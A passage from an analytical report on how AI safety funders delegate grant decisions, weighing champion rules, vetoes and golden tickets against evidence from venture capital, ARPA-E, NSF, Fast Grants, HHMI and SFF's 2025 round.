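Venture capital firms face a similar choice. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 55 of the largest American firms. The 35 that answered had investment committees of about ten partners on average. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% of these firms let one partner go ahead whatever the others think. Another 30% let one partner go ahead unless a colleague vetoes the deal. Vetoes seem to be rare, since 90% said the other partners would vote for a seed deal if one partner was enthusiastic enough.

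The same firms change their rule as companies mature. Only 20% let one partner decide at the next stage of investment, and even fewer do for companies that are already growing. The partners and their habits are much the same at each stage, so the change probably comes from differences between the investments.

Malenko and colleagues explain it with a model in which a company's value is the sum of several characteristics, such as its technology, market and team, and each partner can judge one of them. The best voting rule depends on how far extreme values lie from typical ones. If two strangers have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall, but if they have a combined fortune of $2 billion, one of them probably has almost all of it. When characteristics vary as fortunes do, an outstanding company usually has one extraordinary strength and is otherwise ordinary. Only one partner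 sees that strength, so a majority votes the company down. A majority would recognise an outstanding company if characteristics varied as heights do, because the company would be good in most respects.

Data on returns fit this explanation. Malenko and colleagues examined 8,603 investment rounds. At least three-quarters of the seed rounds returned nothing, while the best 1% returned at least 125 times the investment. Later rounds failed less often, and the best 1% of them returned at least 20 times the investment.

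They also calculated how the rules would perform in a hypothetical firm whose five partners can together judge a quarter of what matters about each company. The table gives the chance of making at least one investment that returns ten times its cost or more.

| Rule | One investment | A fund with 25 investments |
|---|---|---|
| One partner is enough | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| Majority | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| Unanimity | 0.65% | 15.0% |

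The paper notes that this exaggerates the difference by assuming that partners' opinions are independent. The survey did not compare the returns of firms with different voting rules, so it is evidence of what successful firms do, but not of whether the rule made them successful. In a later version of the paper, accepted by the *Journal of Finance*, the investors said they used the rule to catch outliers (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2024, *Catching outliers*).

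The rule affects how people vote as well as how the organisation counts the votes. In the model, a partner votes yes if the characteristic she can judge scores above some bar. Suppose there are *N* partners and a project needs *k* votes. Let *A* be the average score among those above the bar, *B* the average among those below it, and *I* the cost of the investment. The bar *t* is then the value at which

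*t* + (*k* − 1) × *A* + (*N* − *k*) × *B* = *I*.

A partner's vote makes a difference only when exactly *k* − 1 of her colleagues vote yes, so she should vote as if that were the case. Under a champion rule, she should therefore assume that all the others saw something below the bar.

Suppose five partners score each project, their scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a project is worth funding if its five scores add up to more than 4. If one vote is enough (the champion rule), a partner should vote yes only when her score is above 8. The threshold is 1.3 under a majority rule and −5.3 under unanimity. With these thresholds, the champion rule passes 41% of projects, the majority rule 38% and unanimity 26%. These pass rates differ far less than those in the table for Sah and Stiglitz's comparison, where the judges voted the same way under every rule.

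The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson adopted a one-vote rule because it wanted to make more investments. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses this case to warn that, in general, lowering the threshold for approval also makes each member less inclined to vote yes, so a new rule may not have the effect its designers wanted. This caution is good for donors. A regrantor who knows that nobody else will check her judgement has reason to be stricter than a committee member.

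But she will be harder to please only if she wants what the donor wants. In the model, the champion rule loses its advantage when partners care too much about their own pet projects. Malenko and colleagues suggest that this is why large companies seldom use the rule to choose research projects. Venture capital partners usually share in their fund's profits, so unlike regrantors, they lose some money when they back a bad pet project.

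### Golden tickets

Some science funders give each reviewer one chance to overrule the panel, known as a *golden ticket* or wildcard. Denmark's Villum Foundation does this in the Villum Experiment, a programme for untested ideas in science and engineering that have a small chance of a large payoff. Reviewers aren't told who wrote the proposals. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three of the panel's 21 members rate each proposal independently, and each member can cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every proposal that gets one.

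Foundation staff and a working group then read the leading applicants' CVs to check that they have the expertise to do the work, and the board makes the final decision. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025* notes that everyone the panel put forward in earlier rounds passed this check. So a reviewer who casts a decisive vote backs an idea without knowing whose it is, and can't use the vote to help a friend unless she recognises the proposal. Regrantors in AI safety, by contrast, often back a person they know.

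A single vote also makes each reviewer choose one favourite, which is the kind of ranking a champion rule needs. But the proposal must first reach someone who loves it. If one reviewer in ten would love a proposal and three read it, there is only a 27% chance that at least one of them will love it. With ten readers, the chance rises to 65%. More readings take more time, and the foundation was already worried about its panel's reading load. In 2025 it drew lots to decide which researchers could submit a full proposal. AI safety delegates face the same constraint, because they can champion an odd project only if they hear about it.

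When reviewers use their tickets matters too. Feliciani's *Wildcard in the review panel* distinguishes tickets used before reviewers know their colleagues' opinions from tickets used during or after the discussion. A reviewer who uses her ticket early is less influenced by the group, but she may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. She can avoid this by waiting, but then she may not dare to use it once she learns that everybody else dislikes her favourite.

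There is little evidence on whether golden tickets find better projects. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) analysed 2,041 applications to the Villum Experiment, but it studied differences between men and women and assumed that ranked scores alone decided the grants. Feliciani thinks it will take many years to collect enough cases, because few projects win only because of a ticket. Villum's panel can cast at most 21 decisive votes in a round. Even if every one of them funded a project that would otherwise have been rejected, and 5% of those projects became hits, ten rounds would produce about ten hits.

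A larger funder could learn faster. Granted's *NSF Grants* (2026), a blog for grant applicants, reports that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) introduced golden tickets in a memo of 10 September 2026. A golden ticket lets one reviewer save a proposal the panel would reject. The NSF has created an Office of Metascience to test its new initiatives and drop those that don't work. It could test golden tickets by drawing lots to decide which tickets take effect, then comparing the projects that got money with those that lost the draw.

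### Projects that could do harm

In the examples so far, a bad project only wastes the grant. Malenko and colleagues similarly limit how bad a characteristic can be in their model, while allowing it to be extremely good. This is reasonable for investors, who can't lose more than they put in. But some AI safety projects could do harm that far exceeds their cost. A research method might make AI systems more capable without making them much safer, a report might explain how to misuse a biological technique, or a clumsy campaign might turn politicians against the whole field.

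Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the danger *the unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who acts is usually the one who rates the action most highly, and that person may have made the largest error in judging it. The more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will be badly wrong.

Suppose a project would do serious harm, and each delegate who considers it has a 5% chance of missing the danger and funding it. If Manifund's 13 regrantors all consider it, there is a 49% chance that at least one will fund it. With the roughly 40 people who make fast grants for SFF, the chance is 87%, and with the Future Fund's hundred regrantors it would have been over 99%. These figures are too high for most projects, because no applicant reaches every delegate and delegates often recognise the same dangers.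 But the people behind a harmful project may sincerely believe in it and keep asking until one delegate agrees.

Regrantors can protect against this without a new rule. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position act less readily than their own judgement suggests, by sharing what they know or by doing what the group as a whole would choose. A regrantor who finds that nobody has funded an apparently excellent project should ask why. Often she can't tell whether the others turned it down or never heard of it. A shared list of refusals, with reasons, would help her more than the list of grants that Manifund publishes.

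A *veto* strengthens this protection. Three in ten of the venture capital firms in the survey allow one at the seed stage. But a veto lets the most pessimistic person decide instead of the most optimistic. If each of four colleagues would independently veto 10% of good projects by mistake, a champion would lose about a third of her good projects. The donor can reduce this loss by allowing vetoes only for specific harms, so that nobody can block a project just because they think it will fail.

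She can also have her staff screen for harm and let the delegates judge merit, as the Future Fund did. If the staff catch 80% of harmful projects, the 49% chance in the example falls to about 10%. With a hundred delegates, the chance would be about 20% instead of nearly 100%, as long as the staff remember what they refused. A separate check by each donor is weaker, because an applicant who fails one check can try the next donor.

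Discussing a project before anyone commits money is a milder protection. It helps most when one person knows something the others don't, such as that a similar project has already caused trouble, and less when everyone knows the same facts but disagrees about the risk. A persuasive champion can also talk the others out of well-founded doubts.

Lightcone Commons has no vetoes and relies on discussion instead. Habryka can refuse to send a payment through the platform's own charity or company, but the donor can still pay the recipient directly. Donors who give individuals budgets for fast grants can review each grant themselves, leave a simple check to the platform's staff, or let the money go out at once.

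Donors with strongly opposed views might use vetoes mostly against one another, and a veto on the platform wouldn't stop a determined donor from paying outside it. These are good reasons not to let donors veto one another's ordinary grants, but weaker reasons to let a delegate send money without a check for harm, because a donor can require that check without giving any rival power over her grants.

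### Who backed what in SFF's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results offer some evidence of how a champion rule works with real money. They list how much each track recommended for each of 88 projects, as well as recommendations from the round's simulated recommender, which SFF calls the *Synthetic Mean Recommender*. Its average gives each of the twelve people equal influence, and Tallinn could assign money to it as he could to a real person.

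| Source | People | Money recommended | Money per person if split equally | Projects it alone supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $14.97m | $2.5m | 10 |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $13.99m | $4.7m | 17 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $1.80m | $0.6m | 3 |
| Simulated average | none | $3.58m | – | 0 |

The simulated average directed about a tenth of the money. That is more than the typical recommender directed, but much less than the simulated average would have directed if Tallinn had wanted the group's average opinion to decide the round.

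Thirty of the 88 projects got all their money from one track. These were mostly small grants, adding up to about $4.5 million, or 13% of the total. The largest was $754,000 from the Main Track to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The count is only a rough measure of how many projects had a single champion, because a track contains three or six people, and several of them may have backed the same project. It also leaves out projects that got nearly all their money from one track and a token sum from another.

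| Project | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $286,000 | $47,000 | $48,000 | $402,000 | $783,000 |

PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, got 99% of its recommendation from the Freedom Track and nothing from the simulated average. FAR AI, a research organisation, got 74% of its recommendation from the average. To see how this can happen, suppose three recommenders each value their own favourite at 10 and the other two favourites at zero, and all three value a fourth project at 6. If each has enough money for one grant, the three favourites get funded and the fourth project gets nothing. In the average,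 each favourite scores 3.3 and the fourth project scores 6, so a simulated recommender funds the fourth project first. Adding the simulated recommender to the other three therefore funds a project that everyone likes but nobody ranks first, while each recommender still chooses their own favourite.

PIBBSS may have received nothing from the average because the Freedom Track had already supported it so generously, so this doesn't show that the panel as a whole thought little of it. The same is true of the other 56 projects that got nothing from the average. Together, the 57 projects received about $16.8 million, almost half the money in the round. If the whole budget had followed the average, funding would have reached much further down the list and included some of these projects. A pure averaging rule would therefore have left out roughly 57 projects at most, and possibly far fewer.

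The table also can't show whether the champions chose well, because it gives amounts of money rather than results and leaves out the projects that the round turned down. A great success by PIBBSS would not be enough to show that the Freedom Track's enthusiasm was a good guide, since the track backed dozens of other projects and a fair test would have to count their failures too. The test would also need to compare the track's projects with projects that recommenders supported on average, using judges who did not know which were which.

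An average does not guarantee consensus either. SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a recommendation, which records their objection without blocking the grant. Recommenders disowned two projects in the list. Zig Zag Technology received $30,000, all from the Freedom Track. Ovelle Bio received $667,000, including $108,000 from the simulated average, even though at least two recommenders objected. Its supporters apparently rated it highly enough to outweigh the objections.

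## Do individual choosers and person-based grants produce more hits?

SFF has published who backed which project in 2025, but it is too early to tell which succeeded. For decades, government science agencies have let single officials choose grants, and researchers have traced some of that money to the resulting papers, patents and companies. Others have studied grants that are "person-based" in the second sense, which leave a scientist free to decide what to work on.

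### One director and three reviewers

The most detailed record comes from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds high-risk energy technology. It borrowed its method from DARPA, the military agency that supported the research behind the internet. ARPA-E hires scientists and engineers as programme directors, who each design a programme around a technical problem, such as making cheaper batteries for electric cars, and invite proposals. Directors serve renewable three-year terms and have wide discretion over which proposals to recommend for funding, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). The agency's head makes the formal decision but almost always accepts the director's recommendation.

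ARPA-E also asks outside experts to score every full proposal, although directors can ignore the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used these scores in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* to work out what a conventional panel would have funded. They studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, with an average of three reviews each. In the battery programme, for example, the director funded 9 of 74 proposals, so Goldstein and Kearney took the nine with the highest average scores as the panel's choice. They called a funded proposal from outside that group "promoted".

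Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted. If directors had ignored the scores completely, about 69% would have been promoted. Directors therefore agreed with the reviewers more often than chance would explain, but they still departed from the scores often.

The directors also behaved much like people following a champion rule, often funding proposals that one reviewer loved and another hated. When Goldstein and Kearney held a proposal's lowest score constant, each extra point on its highest score raised the chance of funding by 16 percentage points. The lowest score made almost no difference. Among proposals with the same average score, disagreement between reviewers also raised the chance of funding, though this result was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews.

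Directors seemed to like proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after accounting for the scores. This finding is less secure than it looks, because only 2% of reviews used the word and it was one of fifteen that Goldstein and Kearney tried. If none of the fifteen were really related to funding, there would be roughly a one in seven chance that at least one would pass the test that "creative" passed.

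Some promoted proposals may have won because the director, who read every proposal, wanted several different approaches to the same problem. No single reviewer could see this reason, and half the reviewers read six proposals or fewer. A director with four good proposals for lithium batteries might reasonably fund a weaker one for a different chemistry.

The table compares the results of promoted projects with those of funded projects that had high average scores, adjusting for grant size, programme and organisation type. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

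| Result by early 2016 | All 165 projects | Difference for promoted projects | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | −20 to +25 |
| Private investment, a new company, a product or similar | 32% | +3.1 points | −14 to +20 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 points | −17 to +13 |

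Goldstein and Kearney conclude that promoted projects did equally well on average, but the ranges are too wide to show much more than that they were not obviously worse. The last row is the closest to a hit rate, and only about 13 projects achieved all three results, so promoted projects could have succeeded much more or much less often without the study detecting it. But in another of the paper's comparisons, projects that directors funded despite a poor lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

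The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody recorded what became of the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down. A director improves on the panel only if the promoted projects do better than these would have. The equal results are still mildly encouraging, because the promoted projects should have done worse if the reviewers' scores contained useful information and the directors had none of their own. But the results would also be equal if neither the reviewers nor the directors could tell which projects would succeed.

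Publications and patent applications are also weak evidence about a strategy that depends on rare, enormous successes. The oldest project in the data had started only six years earlier, and it took much longer than that before the internet's value became clear. The study is a working paper that had not gone through peer review, and Kearney discloses that he works for an investment firm that backs some companies funded by ARPA-E.

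Evidence from postdoctoral fellowships at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is less favourable to official discretion. Staff there can depart from the panel's ranking when they choose whom to fund, but the panel's recommendations have predicted later success as an independent scientist better than the staff's choices have. Staff may have had other aims, such as supporting a neglected subject, so the comparison doesn't test judgement alone. ARPA-E also hired its directors for their expertise in the problem they were trying to solve.

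### Small grants without outside review

ARPA-E's average grant was about $2.4 million. The Small Grants for Exploratory Research programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made grants much closer in size to regrants. Between 1990 and 2006, it let officials give up to $200,000, and later more, for work that a review panel might reject. A scientist usually talked to an official first, then sent a proposal of a few pages, and the official decided without consulting outside reviewers. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reports 4,972 grants worth $284 million, an average of under $60,000.

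One of the grants went to a biologist who suspected that changes in gene activity in a honeybee's brain might alter its behaviour. He had no experimental evidence and no access to the technology he needed, and he assumed that the usual funders of genetic research would not pay for work on bees. The grant let him learn the technique and find a first correlation between gene activity and behaviour. He later published the work in leading journals, and it became one of the foundations of a new field, sociogenomics. Another grant supported early work on reading DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane, before any refereed paper had proposed the method.

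Such cases show that officials sometimes backed outstanding work that had little chance with a panel. Wagner and Alexander also say that more than 10% of the grants led to transformative results. They compare this with the 3% that the National Academies had suggested a funder should expect from high-risk research. The 3% is an expectation, not the measured success rate of similar proposals that went through peer review. There was no control group, and Wagner and Alexander thought none was possible.

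The 10% figure is hard to interpret. At one point the evaluators describe these successes as creating whole new fields of inquiry, which would mean about 500 new fields in sixteen years from one small programme and isn't credible. They identified candidates from what grantees and officials said about the projects, checked a sample against citations and other documents, and describe five cases in detail. Before starting, they expected 10% of projects to have significant results and 1% to have spectacular ones. The programme therefore matched their expectations if the 10% covers significant results, and did ten times better if it covers spectacular ones.

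The survey of grantees gives firmer evidence on a more modest question, whether small grants help scientists win regular funding for risky ideas. It went to more than 4,000 people, and 80% replied. About a quarter said that an extremely important reason for applying was that a panel would find their idea too risky, unconventional, new or controversial. Two-thirds had used the results in a regular proposal to NSF or another funder, or planned to. By Wagner and Alexander's figures, about 40% of respondents had already won a regular grant this way. Many scientists therefore used a small grant to win a panel's approval for an idea they had thought a panel would reject.

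Officials made little use of this freedom. NSF allowed them to spend 5% of its budget on such grants, but a review in 2001 found that they were spending about 0.6%. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward officials for taking risks. They also think that a 10% success rate was too high for a programme meant to take risks, and that officials must have been choosing safe projects. This interpretation makes the programme difficult to judge, because officials could be faulted for poor judgement if few projects succeeded and for too much caution if many did.

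NSF replaced the programme with a similar one called EAGER, and the money again went largely unused. Good Science Project reports that five years after EAGER began, it was giving out only a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should, and suggests that officials were uncomfortable funding work without outside reviewers. A later proposal discussed by Good Science Project would create programme managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants, so they couldn't make regular grants instead.

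### What the Fast Grants survey can prove

Fast Grants, one of the models for Manifund's programme, is a less direct test of this question than its reputation suggests. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020 to fund Covid-19 research, aiming to make decisions within 48 hours. Over the year they raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants, so the average grant was at most about $190,000 unless they raised much more.

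A panel of twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, assessed more than 6,000 Fast Grants applications. According to a16z's *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, at least three people read every funded application, and the organisers looked for projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. This approach is closer to Villum's golden tickets, which let a panel member champion a project, than to a regrantor's budget, which one person controls.

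Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that when the organisers later asked recipients what difference the money had made, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a successful Covid-19 spit test developed at Yale, whose School of Public Health had not provided money in time.

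Recipients have a reason to speak well of a grant when the funder asks about it. They may also underestimate their chances of getting money elsewhere. The organisers could have checked by asking some of the roughly 5,700 rejected applicants whether they had done the work anyway. If half had, the 64% would look too high. Government funding was also unusually slow at the time, which made a quick private grant more useful than it would normally be. By May 2020, the NIH had not funded any of the many Covid-19 proposals from the University of California, Berkeley.

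Even if every answer was accurate, the survey would measure how much the work depended on the money, not how many projects became outstanding successes. A funder could support only work that nobody else would pay for and still have no hits. For AI safety, the survey supports making grants quickly when a delay would end a project, but it provides little evidence about who should choose the grants.

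### How good is the panel?

The case for individual choosers depends partly on how badly panels perform, and critics often point to disagreement among reviewers. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH panels and had 43 scientists assess the same 25 applications. They found no agreement, with two ratings of the same application differing on average as much as two ratings of different ones. Even reviewers who listed similar strengths and weaknesses gave different scores.

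All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, some after a rejection. Reviewers would probably have agreed more if the set had included clearly weak ones. The experiment is therefore a better guide to close decisions than to the whole review process.

Disagreement is also a poor argument for letting one person decide. Suppose that reviewers' scores consist of a project's true quality plus independent errors, and that any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of *r*. The correlation between the average of *k* reviewers' scores and true quality is then

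√(*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)).

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores (*r*) is 0.2, one reviewer's score has a correlation of about 0.45 with quality. This rises to about 0.65 for the average of three reviewers and 0.85 for the average of ten. The less reviewers agree, the more a donor gains by averaging several of them. Replacing the panel with one ordinary member would make the choices worse.

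An individual can do better than a panel's average only by knowing more than the average reviewer or by avoiding an error that reviewers share, since averaging doesn't remove shared errors. Dislike of unfamiliar ideas may be such an error. Goldstein and Kearney cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which reviewers systematically marked down more novel proposals. They also cite research linking novelty to high impact. A donor therefore has to ask what a delegate knows that reviewers don't, because disagreement among reviewers doesn't show that the delegate would choose better.

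Review panels have some ability to predict which grants will succeed. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with worse panel scores led to less successful research, even after Li and Agha accounted for each scientist's publications, past grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications.

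In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) answered that NIH panels now make most of their hard decisions among very good proposals. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20% and found that the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones. Goldstein and Kearney summarise the reply as showing that only the very best scores had any predictive value, which was no help to funders in judging the majority of grants. They also cite work by Lauer and colleagues, who found no link between score and productivity at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size.

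These findings are compatible, because a panel can separate strong proposals from weak ones and still be unable to tell the tenth best from the fifteenth. If that is right, a funder loses little by taking the final choice away from the panel, but an individual won't necessarily make that choice well. A lottery among the finalists might do equally well at lower cost. The findings also don't support skipping the first screening, as a regrantor does when funding a friend's unreviewed idea.

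Both sides in this exchange could study only funded proposals, so, as with ARPA-E, they lacked data on rejected ones. They also counted citations, which an AI safety project may never produce even if it stops a company from making a serious mistake.

### Grants that leave scientists free

The best-known evidence for funding people rather than projects comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity for biomedical research. In the years the main study covers, it appointed scientists for five years at a time, let them change direction without permission and usually renewed them at least once, even after a slow start. Those who failed a later review got about two more years of funding while they found other support. The institute has since lengthened its terms to seven years. An ordinary NIH grant pays for a particular project over three to five years, and a scientist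 with few results will struggle to renew it.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. It weighted the comparison group so that the two groups had similar records before the investigators were appointed. After their appointments, the investigators published 39% more papers than would otherwise have been expected, and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%.

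Howard Hughes investigators also published 35% more flops. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it attracted fewer citations, for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. The investigators also moved into new subjects more often, which suggests that they used their freedom to explore.

The increase in flops is hard to interpret because the investigators published more of everything. If a comparison scientist would have published 100 papers, with two in the top 1% and 20 flops, these percentages imply that a Howard Hughes investigator would have published 139, with about four in the top 1% and 27 flops. The share of top papers rises from 2% to 2.8%, while the share of flops hardly changes. So the study is good evidence of more hits per paper, but weaker evidence that those hits came with a higher rate of failure.

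The reason for the increase in hits is less clear. Selection may explain some of it, since the institute tries to appoint people who are about to do their best work, and its reviewers may notice promise that a publication list doesn't show. In that case, some of the investigators would have produced more hits even without the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues treat the extra flops as evidence against this, because rising stars should have fewer flops. Their argument would be stronger if the share of flops had risen, not only the number.

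The appointment also gives a scientist more secure money, a longer term, freedom to drop a project, a lenient first review and a prestigious affiliation all at once, so comparing the two groups cannot show which of these mattered. To separate their effects, the institute would have to appoint a large group of investigators and randomly assign some to three-year terms, some to a strict first review and some to a fixed project. Even then, some selection effects would remain, because the promise of leniency affects who applies. A scientist with an unusual idea that may take eight years, for example, has little reason to compete for three-year grants.

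The parts may also work only together. A lenient review does little for a researcher whose money runs out before her first experiment has failed, and five years of secure funding won't encourage much exploration if one bad result ends her career. A donor who copies only the freedom might get little or none of the benefit.

Two NIH awards allow a rough comparison between funding people and funding projects. Pioneer Awards support exceptionally creative individuals, while Transformative Research Awards support bold projects. Surveys of recipients and senior scientists suggested no significant difference in how transformative the resulting research might be, though NIH (2021) warns that the samples were small and the conclusions should not be treated as firm. If choosing people were by itself the main source of hits, the Pioneer Awards should have had an advantage. They may have had one that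 was too small for these surveys to detect. Both awards are also meant for daring work, and that shared aim may matter more than whether the application describes a person or a project.

In the survey of Fast Grants recipients, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked, Marginal Revolution reports. This shows that ordinary grants restrict what scientists work on, but not that scientists would choose better projects if they had more freedom. Collison drew a similar conclusion from the programme and helped to launch the Arc Institute in 2021, which gives biomedical scientists eight years of funding that isn't tied to a project.

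The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also uses panels of scientists to pick its investigators, so even if the institute caused their success, that isn't evidence for having one person choose.

### What carries over to regranting

Few researchers have studied regranting itself. Asparouhova (2023) profiled the Future Fund's regrantors alongside other early-stage science funders, and discussed how scout programmes, which rely on outsiders to spot promising people, can discover new opportunities and reduce administrative work. Neither claim is about hit rates, so a donor who wants to predict them has to rely on evidence from programmes that only partly resemble regranting.

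| Programme | Who chooses | Typical support | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E | A full-time director who sees outside reviews | $2.4m over 2.7 years | Companies, universities and national laboratories |
| NSF's exploratory grants | A full-time official who talks to the applicant | Under $60,000, for up to two years | Scientists with an untested idea |
| Fast Grants | A team of 20 reviewers | About $190,000 | Researchers working on Covid-19 |
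| Howard Hughes | Panels of scientists | Five years at the time of the study, usually renewed | Accomplished biomedical scientists |
| Future Fund regrants | A part-time regrantor, with a staff check | About $185,000 | Organisations, students and people changing careers |
| Manifund regrants, 2025 cycle | A part-time regrantor, with a light staff check | About $14,000 | Mostly individuals and small projects |

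ARPA-E's directors had far more information than a regrantor does. The 1,216 proposals came from 33 programmes, so a director had on average about 37 proposals and more than 100 written reviews to read before choosing. Some directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores but used the comments. They could also discount reviewers who always marked harshly or wrote outside their field. Manifund asks regrantors for at least five hours a month, and they often consider one project at a time, without anyone else's written opinion. The ARPA-E study is therefore evidence about experts who overrule a panel after reading its arguments. SFF's recommenders are closer to this than regrantors are, because they see many applications and one another's notes, but ARPA-E's directors had much more time.

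A regrantor may make up for this with what she has learned in her day job, as Manifund expects. That advantage holds only within her own field and circle, so she should do worse on proposals from outside them. ARPA-E's programmes offer some support for keeping each chooser to a narrow subject, since the agency hires directors for a particular problem, but its directors did not need to know the applicants personally.

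The prediction that individuals will choose different projects than a panel would, and back more that divide opinion, also carries over reasonably well. At ARPA-E this probably depended on incentives as well as permission. Directors left after a few years, so they had no long career at the agency to protect with safe choices, and Goldstein and Kearney's interviewees described a culture that pushed directors to take risks. NSF's officials had similar permission but mostly left the money unspent. Regrantors also have little need to play safe, because they don't depend on the programme for a living. But they may still fail to use their budgets for lack of time, as more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had by June 2022. Donors should expect some of a delegated budget to go unspent and be ready to move it.

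ARPA-E's staff also managed the projects they chose. According to the National Academies, they could change a project's milestones, budget and timetable while it was under way. On average, projects ran half a year longer and cost about 11% more than planned, because some earned more time and money. This management may explain part of the projects' success, since a director who made a mediocre choice could sometimes improve the project or stop funding it. Manifund credits a regrant to the recipient soon after approving it, so the outcome depends more on the regrantor's first judgement.

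A regrantor can copy some of this by making a small grant first and a larger one if the work goes well. NSF's exploratory grants succeeded in a similar way, except that other funders supplied the larger sum. This is the most plausible route from a $14,000 regrant to a hit. Within a year or two, donors can check how many recipients have won money from a funder who didn't know the regrantor, though such a funder will often be hard to find in a field with a few dozen grantmakers. A second grant is also only a sign that another funder was impressed.

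The Howard Hughes results apply poorly to most regrants. The average regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle would pay a researcher on $100,000 a year for less than two months. Such a grant can let her choose her work, but it doesn't give her time to fail and try again. A regrantor also can't easily promise to tolerate failure later, because a regrantor's budget lasts one year and the next year's depends on what Manifund raises. A fund with money for several years, such as the GTR AI Safety Fund, could make that promise even if a staff or committee chose the recipients. A donor who believes the Howard Hughes study should therefore care more about the length of grants than about who picks them.

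The recipients also differ. Howard Hughes investigators and the scientists in the comparison group had already done excellent research and had ideas they needed money to pursue, whereas many regrants go to students and people new to AI safety. Freedom may help someone less if they don't yet know which questions matter, and a newcomer may learn more from a supervisor than from an extra year working alone. The research on elite scientists can't settle this because it includes almost no students or newcomers.

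NSF's exploratory grants provide a closer parallel for researchers who move into AI safety from other fields. Wagner and Alexander found that the most promising recipients included established scientists who were moving into a new subject, and that many of the best projects applied a tool from one discipline in another. AI safety attracts people from physics, mathematics, security and neuroscience who have a record elsewhere but no standing in the new field, so a foundation that looks for relevant experience could easily turn them down. If regrantors have an advantage over a panel, it should show up first in grants to these people, especially where the regrantor helped to shape the idea. Wagner and Alexander thought many of the best projects grew out of conversations between an official and a scientist, partly because scientists often didn't realise how important their own proposals might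 be.

None of these programmes provides direct evidence for the central prediction, that a single chooser produces a higher hit rate. To test it, a funder would have to identify two groups of projects, those that one judge loved and most rejected and those that most judges approved of but nobody loved. It would then have to fund a random selection from each group and follow all the projects for years. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding research, and the Research on Research Institute, which studies such questions with funders, are better placed to arrange this than any AI safety donor. The main obstacle is the sample size required. If one method had a hit rate of 5% and the other 10%, a trial would need about 430 funded projects from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. By comparison, Manifund's regrantors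 made 331 grants in their first three years.

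## What have regrants in AI safety achieved so far?

Without such a trial, donors have to judge regranting in AI safety mostly by the results of individual grants. Manifund's appeal for the 2026 programme lists six successes. They are the first five and the eighth in a ranking of every past regrant that Anthropic's Claude model produced for the appeal.

| Recipient | Regrant | Date | Regrantors | Later history, according to Manifund |
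|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom | $2,500 and $25,000 | July 2023 | Austin Chen, Marcus Abramovitch | Built interpretability tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | August 2023 | Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch | Merged into Resolution, which won a $160m grant |
| Apollo Research | $335,000 | August–December 2023 | Tristan Hume, Evan Hubinger, Marcus Abramovitch | Grew from 8 people to about 40 and tests models for AI companies |
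| ChinaTalk | $38,000 | September 2023–August 2024 | Joel Becker, Evan Hubinger | Grew from a part-time newsletter to five full-time staff |
| Rob Long | $7,200 | October 2023 | Joel Becker | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2m |
| WMDP benchmark | $190,000 | January 2024 | Dan Hendrycks | Became the standard test of hazardous knowledge in AI models |

These grants total about $741,000, or 15% of what Manifund's regrantors had given by July 2026.

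### What the recipients and later funders report

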